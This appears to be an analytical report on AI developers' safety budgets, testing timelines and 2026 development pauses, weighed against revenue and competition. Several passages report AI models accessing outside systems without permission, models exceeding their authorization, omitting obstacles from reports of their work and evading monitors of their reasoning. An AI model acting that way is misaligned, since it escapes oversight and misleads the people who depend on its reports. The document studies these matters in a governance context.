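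In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a definition that a company couldn't escape by renaming its work. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as safety. A developer that wants to look responsible has an incentive to label capability research as safety work.

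### What the public figures show

CBS News asked several AI developers in April 2025 what share of their computing power went to safety research, and none gave a number. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety. For research that AI carried out, the share was 12 per cent.

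Anthropic classified work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, so counting that work as safety would raise the safety figure. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports another of the company's caveats, that safety research usually needs less computing than training the largest models. A safety team could therefore have many people and ideas but use few chips. However, the figure covers only one week, and Anthropic measured it itself.

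Spending figures are older and even less informative about safety. Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, had earlier estimated the breakdown of Anthropic's spending and compared it with that of two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026.

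| | Anthropic, 2025 (estimate) | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Computing for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing to serve customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | | 27% | 15% |

Epoch's categories don't include safety, but Epoch chose them itself and may have merged finer ones. The two Chinese companies' figures come from their listing documents. The Anthropic figures come from press reports, and Epoch calls them somewhat speculative. The total for Anthropic was about $3 billion too low.

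We can still use the table for a rough conversion. On Epoch's figures, about 60 per cent of Anthropic's computing budget went to research and training. If the same was true of the $7.33 billion, and if 6 per cent of that part went to safety as in July 2026, safety research used about $0.27 billion of computing in 2025, or 2 per cent of operating expenses. Including salaries would raise that share, but we can only guess by how much. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, but we can't tell from that total how many worked on safety. If safety took between 5 and 10 per cent of Anthropic's non-computing spending, its full share of operating expenses would be between 4 and 6 per cent.

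OpenAI's costs were much larger. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites audited accounts for 2025 that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. They show costs of $34 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion. Close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power. Any estimate of safety spending at either company therefore depends heavily on how much of the computing bill we assign to safety.

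### A month's delay against half the budget

Anthropic's third-quarter results in The Tech Portal imply costs of about $17.5 billion. If safety took 5 per cent of that, the safety budget would have been $0.88 billion, and halving it would have saved $0.44 billion. The 5 per cent share is hypothetical, though the rough conversion suggests it isn't absurd.

Revenue grew by $5.4 billion in that quarter, from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion. If that growth had come one month later, Anthropic would have lost about a third of it, or $1.8 billion, which is four times what it would have saved by halving its safety budget.

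That comparison assumes that revenue grows by the same number of dollars each month. If it grew by a steady percentage instead, the loss would be about $2 billion. The loss is also measured in revenue, whereas the budget cut adds directly to profit. In the first half of the year, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for the computing that served its customers, so $1.8 billion of revenue was worth roughly $1.5 billion to it.

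The most doubtful assumption is that all the growth depended on the delayed model. Anthropic's draft prospectus partly supports this, saying that new models drive usage and revenue and that the company needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. But The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that a typical group of customers was spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier. Some of them must have been finding more work for models they already had. The delay would still cost more than the cut would save if the new model accounted for at least about 30 per cent of the quarter's growth. That seems likely, because most of the company's revenue comes from models less than six months old.

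The comparison depends on the time period, because a smaller safety budget saves money every quarter and a single late release loses revenue only once. Over a year, halving the budget would save about $1.75 billion, nearly as much as the revenue lost in a one-month delay. It is fairer to compare permanently halving the budget with testing every model for an extra month, since both are lasting policies. The extra testing would keep revenue a month behind where it would otherwise be, which at third-quarter growth rates would cost $1.8 billion a quarter.

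At slower growth the result reverses. For the company in the earlier valuation example, which grows 50 per cent a year with a 30 per cent margin, running permanently a month late would lower its value by about 3 per cent, while permanently halving a safety budget of 5 per cent of costs would raise it by nearly 6 per cent. Avoiding the delay is worth more only if revenue at least doubles every year. Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than that in the third quarter, and Melius Research expects it to keep doubling until 2029. A developer whose growth had slowed to 50 per cent, which is still very fast for a large company, would already have a stronger financial reason to cut the safety budget than to shorten testing by a month.

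Even now, $0.44 billion isn't negligible to managers trying to report a profit, because saving it would have removed about three-quarters of Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss. If analysts begin to judge the company by whether it makes an operating profit each quarter, a safety budget that is a tiny share of revenue could look large when the company narrowly misses that target.

### Computing power that customers would buy

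Computing used for safety can cost a company much more in lost sales than the expense recorded in its accounts. In the first half, Anthropic earned a dollar of revenue for every 15 cents it spent on computing. At that rate, while customers are waiting for capacity, moving a dollar's worth of computing from safety tests to sales would bring in almost $7.

The real temptation to take computing from safety research is smaller, because a company can often buy more capacity instead, as Anthropic did in the third quarter at much higher prices than usual. Safety research also isn't the only work that could lose computing, since training new models uses the same chips as serving customers. But a developer can take computing from safety researchers without dismissing anyone or announcing a cut. The researchers then wait longer, run smaller experiments or test a smaller model, while the salary budget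 stays the same.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, which is the company's best-known promise about safety.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received anything close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Fortune's sources, about half a dozen people familiar with the team, were anonymous, but their account is consistent with what Leike wrote publicly when he resigned that month, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year after announcing it.

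The promise was also vague. According to Fortune, OpenAI never told the team whether it would get its 20 per cent every year, a quarter of it each year, or most of it in the fourth year. The promise covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would have become less important over time even if OpenAI had kept it. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20 per cent of the starting amount is less than 1 per cent of the total after three years.

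OpenAI could pay for chips with Microsoft's backing, but it couldn't get enough of them. In November 2023 it stopped accepting new subscribers to the paid version of ChatGPT because it lacked the capacity to serve them. The shortage suggests that a well-funded developer will ration computing power for safety before it rations money, though it doesn't excuse a broken promise.

### Small budgets at Boeing

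Boeing had to repeat much of its safety work, including inspections, for every aircraft, so cutting an hour of inspection from each one saved hundreds of hours a year. In 2019 The Seattle Times reported that Boeing planned to eliminate around 900 quality inspectors' jobs over two years. An AI developer tests a model before releasing it and then sells the same model to millions of people, so the testing cost per customer soon becomes trivial.

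Monitoring is different because the company has to screen each new request for misuse, so the classifiers' work doubles when usage doubles. This makes monitoring the closest equivalent to factory inspection at an AI developer, and the part of safety where Boeing's kind of cost-cutting would be most profitable. It would be especially profitable when capacity is short, because the classifiers run on chips that could be used to serve customers.

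Boeing's engineering cuts suggest that safety work can be cut even when it is a small part of a company's spending. In 2012, the MAX programme cut or considered cutting 13,000 hours of testing and support. Even at a generous $1,000 an hour, those hours would have cost $13 million, which is less than half of 1 per cent of the estimated $3 billion cost of putting new engines on the 737 and too little for shareholders to notice. But the programme's managers had their own budget to meet, and test hours were among the things they could control.

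So investors may gain little by pressing for cuts to a small safety budget, but it could still be cut from inside the company. The head of a research group with a fixed allowance of chips and a launch date could make the same choice as the MAX managers, whatever the chief executive thinks about safety. Anthropic's large cash reserves make such choices less necessary, but they don't give the head of a group more chips in the week before a release.

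### Is the budget too small to begin with?

If 5 per cent is far too little to spend on safety, it hardly matters whether investors would gain by cutting it. Boeing weakened checks that decades of accidents had taught engineers to make. Uber and OceanGate had never built adequate checks, and AI developers may not have either. A company can keep its safety budget intact for years and still spend too little to find the dangers.

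In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, later suggested to CBS News that companies should give safety research about a third of their computing power.

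To raise safety's share of its research computing from 6 per cent to a third, Anthropic would have to increase its safety computing more than fivefold. On the rough figures for 2025, the extra chips would have cost about $1.2 billion, or nearly a tenth of its operating expenses. If it couldn't buy more chips and had to take them from capability research, that work would lose 29 per cent of its computing power, and a minimum share would then delay new models.

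The fraction to spend on safety is a judgement about priorities. Nobody has shown that a third is enough or that a fifth is too little. Five times as much computing also wouldn't necessarily produce five times as much safety, especially if too few experienced researchers are available to use it well.

*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project dated August 2026, suggests that the US government might require developers to use at least 25 per cent of their computing for safety research and 70 per cent for serving outside customers. That would leave 5 per cent for making models more capable. The safety minimum would start at about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it for capability research disguised as safety research.

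To discourage companies from passing off work that improves their models as safety research, the proposal would require them to publish the code and results of this research, with limited exceptions. A company that used the computing allowance to improve its models would then pay for the chips itself and share what it learned with every competitor, so an auditor wouldn't need to decide what counts as safety research. A drawback noted in the proposal is that companies would keep their best methods out of any experiment they had to publish, which could make the research less relevant to the models that matter most. The proposal would also let companies donate the computing power to outside safety organizations.

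Someone would still have to check the shares, and Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that outside auditors confirm that each company uses its known chips as it claims and has no undisclosed ones. Such an audit would have exposed the ambiguity in OpenAI's promise early, because the auditor would have had to ask what the 20 per cent was a share of.

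A spending rule doesn't cover what a developer should do when a test goes badly. A company could spend a third of its budget on safety research, discover that its new model deceives people, and release it anyway. For that reason, AI Futures Project considers a limit on risk better in principle, with several outside assessors estimating how much danger each company creates. Its example limit is a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month, which it calls enormously high compared with the FAA's limit of one in a billion per flight hour. It also accepts that companies would press the assessors for favourable estimates. Although the share of computing devoted to safety is a cruder measure, an auditor can calculate it.

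A rule that applied to every developer would reduce how much each one loses by being cautious, because its competitors would slow down too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its figures to change if developers coordinated on their pace. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's registration statement plays down how much the company would pay for safety. But Anthropic postponed a training run by at least six weeks without any agreement to coordinate, so the cost of delay doesn't always stop a developer from waiting.

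## What AI developers did when safety conflicted with growth, 2023 to 2026

A decision shows how a company ranks safety against growth only if the safer choice meant a visible sacrifice, such as postponing a launch or turning away a customer. A developer that cared only about sales would still publish safety policies and test its products for faults that annoy buyers. For each decision, we also need the date, the company's stated reason, and any other possible explanation.

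Dates help to separate the possible explanations for a company's change of course. If the company is reacting to investors, the change should come around a funding round or a listing. If it is reacting to competitors, the change should follow their launches. If it fears regulation or damage to its reputation, the change should follow accidents and political news. In 2026 all these events happened within weeks of one another, so the test is rough.

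The record is also lopsided. Companies announce their own pauses and choose how to describe them, while accounts of rushed testing come mostly from employees who spoke anonymously, and some shortcuts have probably never become public.

### Testing to meet a launch date

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model for ChatGPT, on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests into about a week and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to get ahead of Google, and that an analysis after the launch found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's published assessment rated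 the model's persuasiveness as borderline medium, which the company's rules allowed for release. The hurry may have done no harm, but OpenAI couldn't have been sure of that at launch.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers were getting only days with OpenAI's newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That is plausible for tests that run without people, but less so for testers who need time to think of new ways to misuse a model.

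The newspapers' sources mostly blamed competition. Investors may have contributed, since OpenAI had announced SoftBank's $40 billion investment less than two weeks before the Financial Times article. But SoftBank's best-known condition concerned OpenAI's corporate structure, not its release dates. The lack of regulation might also explain the shorter testing, because no American or European law set a minimum testing period.

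Outside testers still work to short timetables. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, got access to OpenAI's current flagship model on 26 October and to updated, nearly final versions on 6 November, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It delivered its report on 13 November, four days before the release. SecureBio found that one layer of protection rarely worked in an early version, and OpenAI supplied another version that refused every request in the same test. With all its protections switched on, the model had refused throughout. Three weeks was enough to find and fix this fault, but a fault that took two months to find, as some in GPT-4 did, would have reached the public.

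### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Four days after the Financial Times article, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous models. OpenAI wrote that it might lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce that it was lowering the requirements, and judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully add to the danger. Google DeepMind had written two months earlier that its adoption of its own safety framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar exception since October 2024.

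There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If a competitor already sells a model that helps people make weapons, safeguards on a second model prevent much less harm, and the company that keeps them loses customers for little benefit. A clause might even discourage carelessness, because a developer gains less from a shortcut if it expects others to copy it.

The clauses have two weaknesses. A developer can't easily inspect a competitor's safeguards and has a commercial interest in judging them weak. And when several developers reserve the same right, the least careful company in the industry can release all the others from their promises.

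### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with published goals and said it would grade its own progress towards them. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that promises by a single company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. The leading team in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race behaves in nearly the same way, taking only as many precautions as its lead allows.

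A technology newsletter, in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, sets the history of this promise beside Anthropic's valuation. With the events of the autumn added, the sequence is:

| Date | Valuation | Anthropic's position on slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | about $4 billion | Promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | The promise still stands |
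| February 2026 | $380 billion | Removes the promise |
| June 2026 | $965 billion | Would pause if its competitors verifiably did the same |
| November 2026 | about $1.8 trillion | Announces that it has delayed a training run on its own |

Anthropic's valuation rose at every funding round, so all its later decisions came at a higher valuation. The first three rows seem to show that the rising valuation made a promise too hard to keep, but someone who looked only at the last three could conclude that a rising valuation makes a company more cautious. The promise also survived a 45-fold increase in Anthropic's value before disappearing after a further doubling. Tech Trenches doesn't claim that the valuation caused the change.

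The timing in February is also some evidence that investors did not cause the change. Anthropic closed its $30 billion funding round on 12 February, while the old promise was still in force, and the new policy took effect on 24 February. However, Anthropic may have told investors about the change in advance.

Kaplan's explanation, competition, fits better. It is also more comfortable to give to a journalist, since a company looks better if competitors forced its decision than if shareholders did. Pressure from competitors and pressure from shareholders are also hard to separate, because a company worth $380 billion loses far more by falling behind than one worth $4 billion.

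Although Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February, it began its longest known delay of a model that same month. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back Mythos, then its most capable model, from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". From April, Anthropic let around 40 companies use Mythos in a restricted programme.

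Anthropic may also have had other motives for the delay. Mythos was very good at finding security holes, and a wave of break-ins after a public release could have ruined the company's reputation. A company that is short of computing power also loses less by limiting access to its most demanding model. The delay didn't stop Anthropic's growth, since its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter. But it lasted four months, which is a long time in an industry where the leading developers are often only a few months apart.

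### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accessed outside computer systems without permission during tests or training. The two leading developers then slowed or stopped some of their work.

| Decision | Length | What it held up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training that prepares models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Work on its latest models |
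| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | Some training, and external cyber tests |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | About 11 days, until 1 October | Training, and testing and use with tools |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Two and a half to seven weeks until its successor | A release planned for October |
| Anthropic delays its next model | At least six weeks, until January | The start of its main training run |

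OpenAI's August pause had no obvious effect on its sales. Axios reported the two-week pause, and OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) had stayed on hold until 28 August. Six days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) that by mid-September Astra accounted for about 13 per cent of the business AI spending tracked by Ramp, an expenses company, compared with 8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable. OpenAI was gaining customers quickly, though it might have done better without the pause.

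The September pause was broader and shorter, lasting 11 days according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI cut its training systems off from the internet, looked for weaknesses in its own defences and restarted on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It didn't announce the restart until 23 October, so many outsiders must have thought training was still paused. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations hadn't checked the fixes.

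Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra put OpenAI at a clearer disadvantage. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but instead released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. For several weeks in between, Anthropic, its main competitor, had what thezvi judged to be clearly the best model available.

OpenAI said it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorization or telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Both are safety problems, but they also make a product hard to sell. A business that lets an AI agent send its emails and edit its files wants the agent to do only what it has permission to do and to report its work honestly. A company with no interest in catastrophic risk might therefore have held the model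 back too.

It is also unclear how much safer the replacement is. According to OpenAI's assessment, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. In some tests it was also better at evading the systems that monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI compared it with the model already on sale, not the shelved GPT-6.1, so it may still be a large improvement on GPT-6.1. But in one of the two respects that had worried OpenAI, customers got a model somewhat worse than the one they already had.

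Anthropic announced its own summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It stopped external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, but released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September. Meta delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg cited this delay while implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together. A delay costs Meta less than it costs OpenAI or Anthropic, because Meta earns most of its money from advertising.

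### Why they paused

Fear of regulation or a damaged reputation fits the timing of the summer and early autumn pauses better than pressure from investors or competitors does. The pauses followed embarrassing incidents and came while politicians were asking questions. The journalist Andrew Moran reports that advocacy groups have since sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

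Genuine alarm would also explain the timing, however. The incidents embarrassed the companies, but they also showed engineers that their controls were failing. Anyone responsible for a system that keeps escaping would want to switch it off for a while, whatever newspapers or regulators thought. We can't distinguish these motives by timing alone, and they probably reinforced each other.

Investors don't seem to have demanded the pauses or punished companies for them. Bloomberg reported in November that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, almost 50% more than in the spring. OpenAI had also put off its stock market listing until 2027. Altman said that concerns about safety made 2026 a bad time to list, while Mint's *How Amodei's stubbornness may become a liability for Anthropic* also mentions financial concerns. OpenAI could raise so much privately that it gave up little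 by waiting.

Competitive conditions may have made pausing easier than usual. OpenAI and Anthropic were both fixing similar problems in August, so neither left the other completely free to pull ahead. Google was less restrained later in the autumn. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a partisan site, counts four frontier models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November.

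### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that within six to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as the one in OpenAI's July incident, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He thought an extra year or two spent on making models do what people intend could greatly reduce the danger.

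The Anthropic co-founder said developers should take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders should confirm that they had. He wasn't asking anyone to stop training. He said Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators whatever its competitors did, but other companies and, eventually, other governments would have to agree to limits on the pace of development. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime, because laws take time to pass.

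Amodei's essay is weak evidence about Anthropic's priorities, because a coordinated slowdown would remove most of the commercial disadvantage of slowing down. He wrote that it would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Evaluators have also tested whether Anthropic will give up commercial advantage for safety. Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given evaluators the full access employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

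Coordination soon looked unlikely. Altman agreed with the essay. Musk also endorsed it but said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown and China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

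When Anthropic's chief executive proposed that everyone slow down, critics suspected commercial motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares at the time. A leader would benefit if the race stopped where it was. But Anthropic's lead was already shrinking. On OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, customers had just spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years. A company being overtaken would also benefit from a slowdown, so Anthropic's position in the race is weak evidence of a commercial motive.

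Alberto mentions another suspicion, that the essay was a marketing ploy before the listing. Warnings about a dangerous technology can make it sound valuable. Yet prospective investors seem to have needed reassurance. Inc. Russia, citing reports by Reuters and The Wall Street Journal, said they were expected to ask how slower releases would affect Anthropic's results and valuation. Anthropic's advisers and existing investors said the effect would be small because its existing models brought in plenty of revenue. But most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old, so the existing ones may not keep earning as much for long.

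A week after the essay, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter Astra. Three sources described the plan, and one said Anthropic was evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision. Some discussions were about balancing new releases against profitability, because rising interest rates had made investors less willing to wait for profits. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three days later.

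This didn't break any promise, because the essay had allowed for new models that were properly tested. But the report is unusually direct evidence of competitors and investors influencing when a developer releases a model. It also suggests that pressure from competitors can conflict with pressure from investors. OpenAI's success was a reason to release something soon, while investors who want profits earlier may prefer a company to spend less on new models.

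### The promise at the listing

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its AI systems were safe and would remain under human control. Hindustan Times quotes him as saying, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." He added that the money from the listing made this promise easier to keep.

His record gives the promise some support. Earlier in the year he refused to give way to the Pentagon over how it could use Anthropic's technology, while Altman was more flexible, according to Mint. In August Anthropic also gave up revenue by cutting off customers who broke its rules. But the company made both decisions while it was private. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if Anthropic now makes decisions for safety that hurt its profits, the share price will react and investors will have reasons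 to apply pressure. The founders could outvote those investors, so the promise depends mainly on whether the founders will accept a lower share price.

Critics noticed that Anthropic's registration statement was less firm than Amodei's speech. Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that the statement makes any slowing beyond the evaluators depend on the whole industry. If he is right, Anthropic could keep its promise to take as long as necessary and still move as fast as its competitors, by judging each time that no more time was necessary.

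The same document contains evidence against this criticism. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic disclosed in the version filed on 26 October that it had recently chosen to delay the main training of a new model by more than a month, to protect it better against theft. Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. It had therefore slowed down in at least one respect without waiting for anyone else, and it disclosed this to investors before selling them shares.

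### The delayed training run

Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the start of training from November to January and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He said no incident had prompted the delay, which had allowed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Anthropic had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it gets better at detecting misuse.

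Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. At the $1.8 billion a month estimated earlier for a third-quarter delay, six weeks would cost about $2.7 billion in revenue. The loss will be smaller if Anthropic makes up some of the time later, and it won't appear in the accounts until the model would otherwise have been on sale.

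The delay may even help Anthropic's results at first. The company was short of computing capacity in the third quarter, and postponing a very large training run leaves chips free for paying customers in November and December, the last months before it reports its first annual results as a listed company. Nothing suggests that this was the reason for the delay, but the delay could cost Anthropic almost no money in the period that investors will examine first.

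Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving later models during the first 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks this delay is absurdly short. He imagines six more generations of Claude before AI becomes extremely dangerous, in which case the rule would add only 12 weeks in total.

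The slowdown would be smaller still, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they wait. If a new model makes research 20 per cent faster than the previous one, a 14-day wait loses less than three days' work. The Straits Times reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, but that figure covers all help from AI, and under the rule researchers would go without only what the newest model adds. Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. On the same assumption, a wait that long would lose 12 to 18 days' work per model.

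Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can tell when the training starts. Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough and what counts as safety research, which it exempts from the 14-day rule. The embedded evaluators could check some of this if they have enough access and are allowed to publish their findings. The newsletter also notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its listing. So far, apart from the first Mythos, Anthropic has delayed future models for longer than anything it was about to sell.

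The delay is one of the few cases in which a developer has knowingly given competitors time to catch up. Competition can't explain it, because OpenAI and Google were releasing new models throughout. Pressure from shareholders can't explain it either, unless investors care more about security than their questions before the listing suggested.

Fear of regulation, or a wish to influence it, explains Amodei's essay better than it explains Anthropic's delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards a law that would bind every developer. A Bulgarian news article, *Страх от загуба на контрол*, notes that the essay appeared as the company was preparing for Democrats to take control of Congress in January. But Anthropic had disclosed the delay eight days before the election, so the Democrats' victory can't have caused it. According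 to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that such a law would let the leading developers write the rules and shut out newcomers. Anthropic would benefit from such a law, and also from one that only made its competitors wait as long as it does.

Amodei says a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. Anthropic faces an easier version of that decision in January, when it has to judge whether its security is good enough to start training. By then, OpenAI and Google will have had two more months to improve their models, and Anthropic will be close to reporting its annual results. Shortly after it reports them, insiders will be free to sell many more of their shares.
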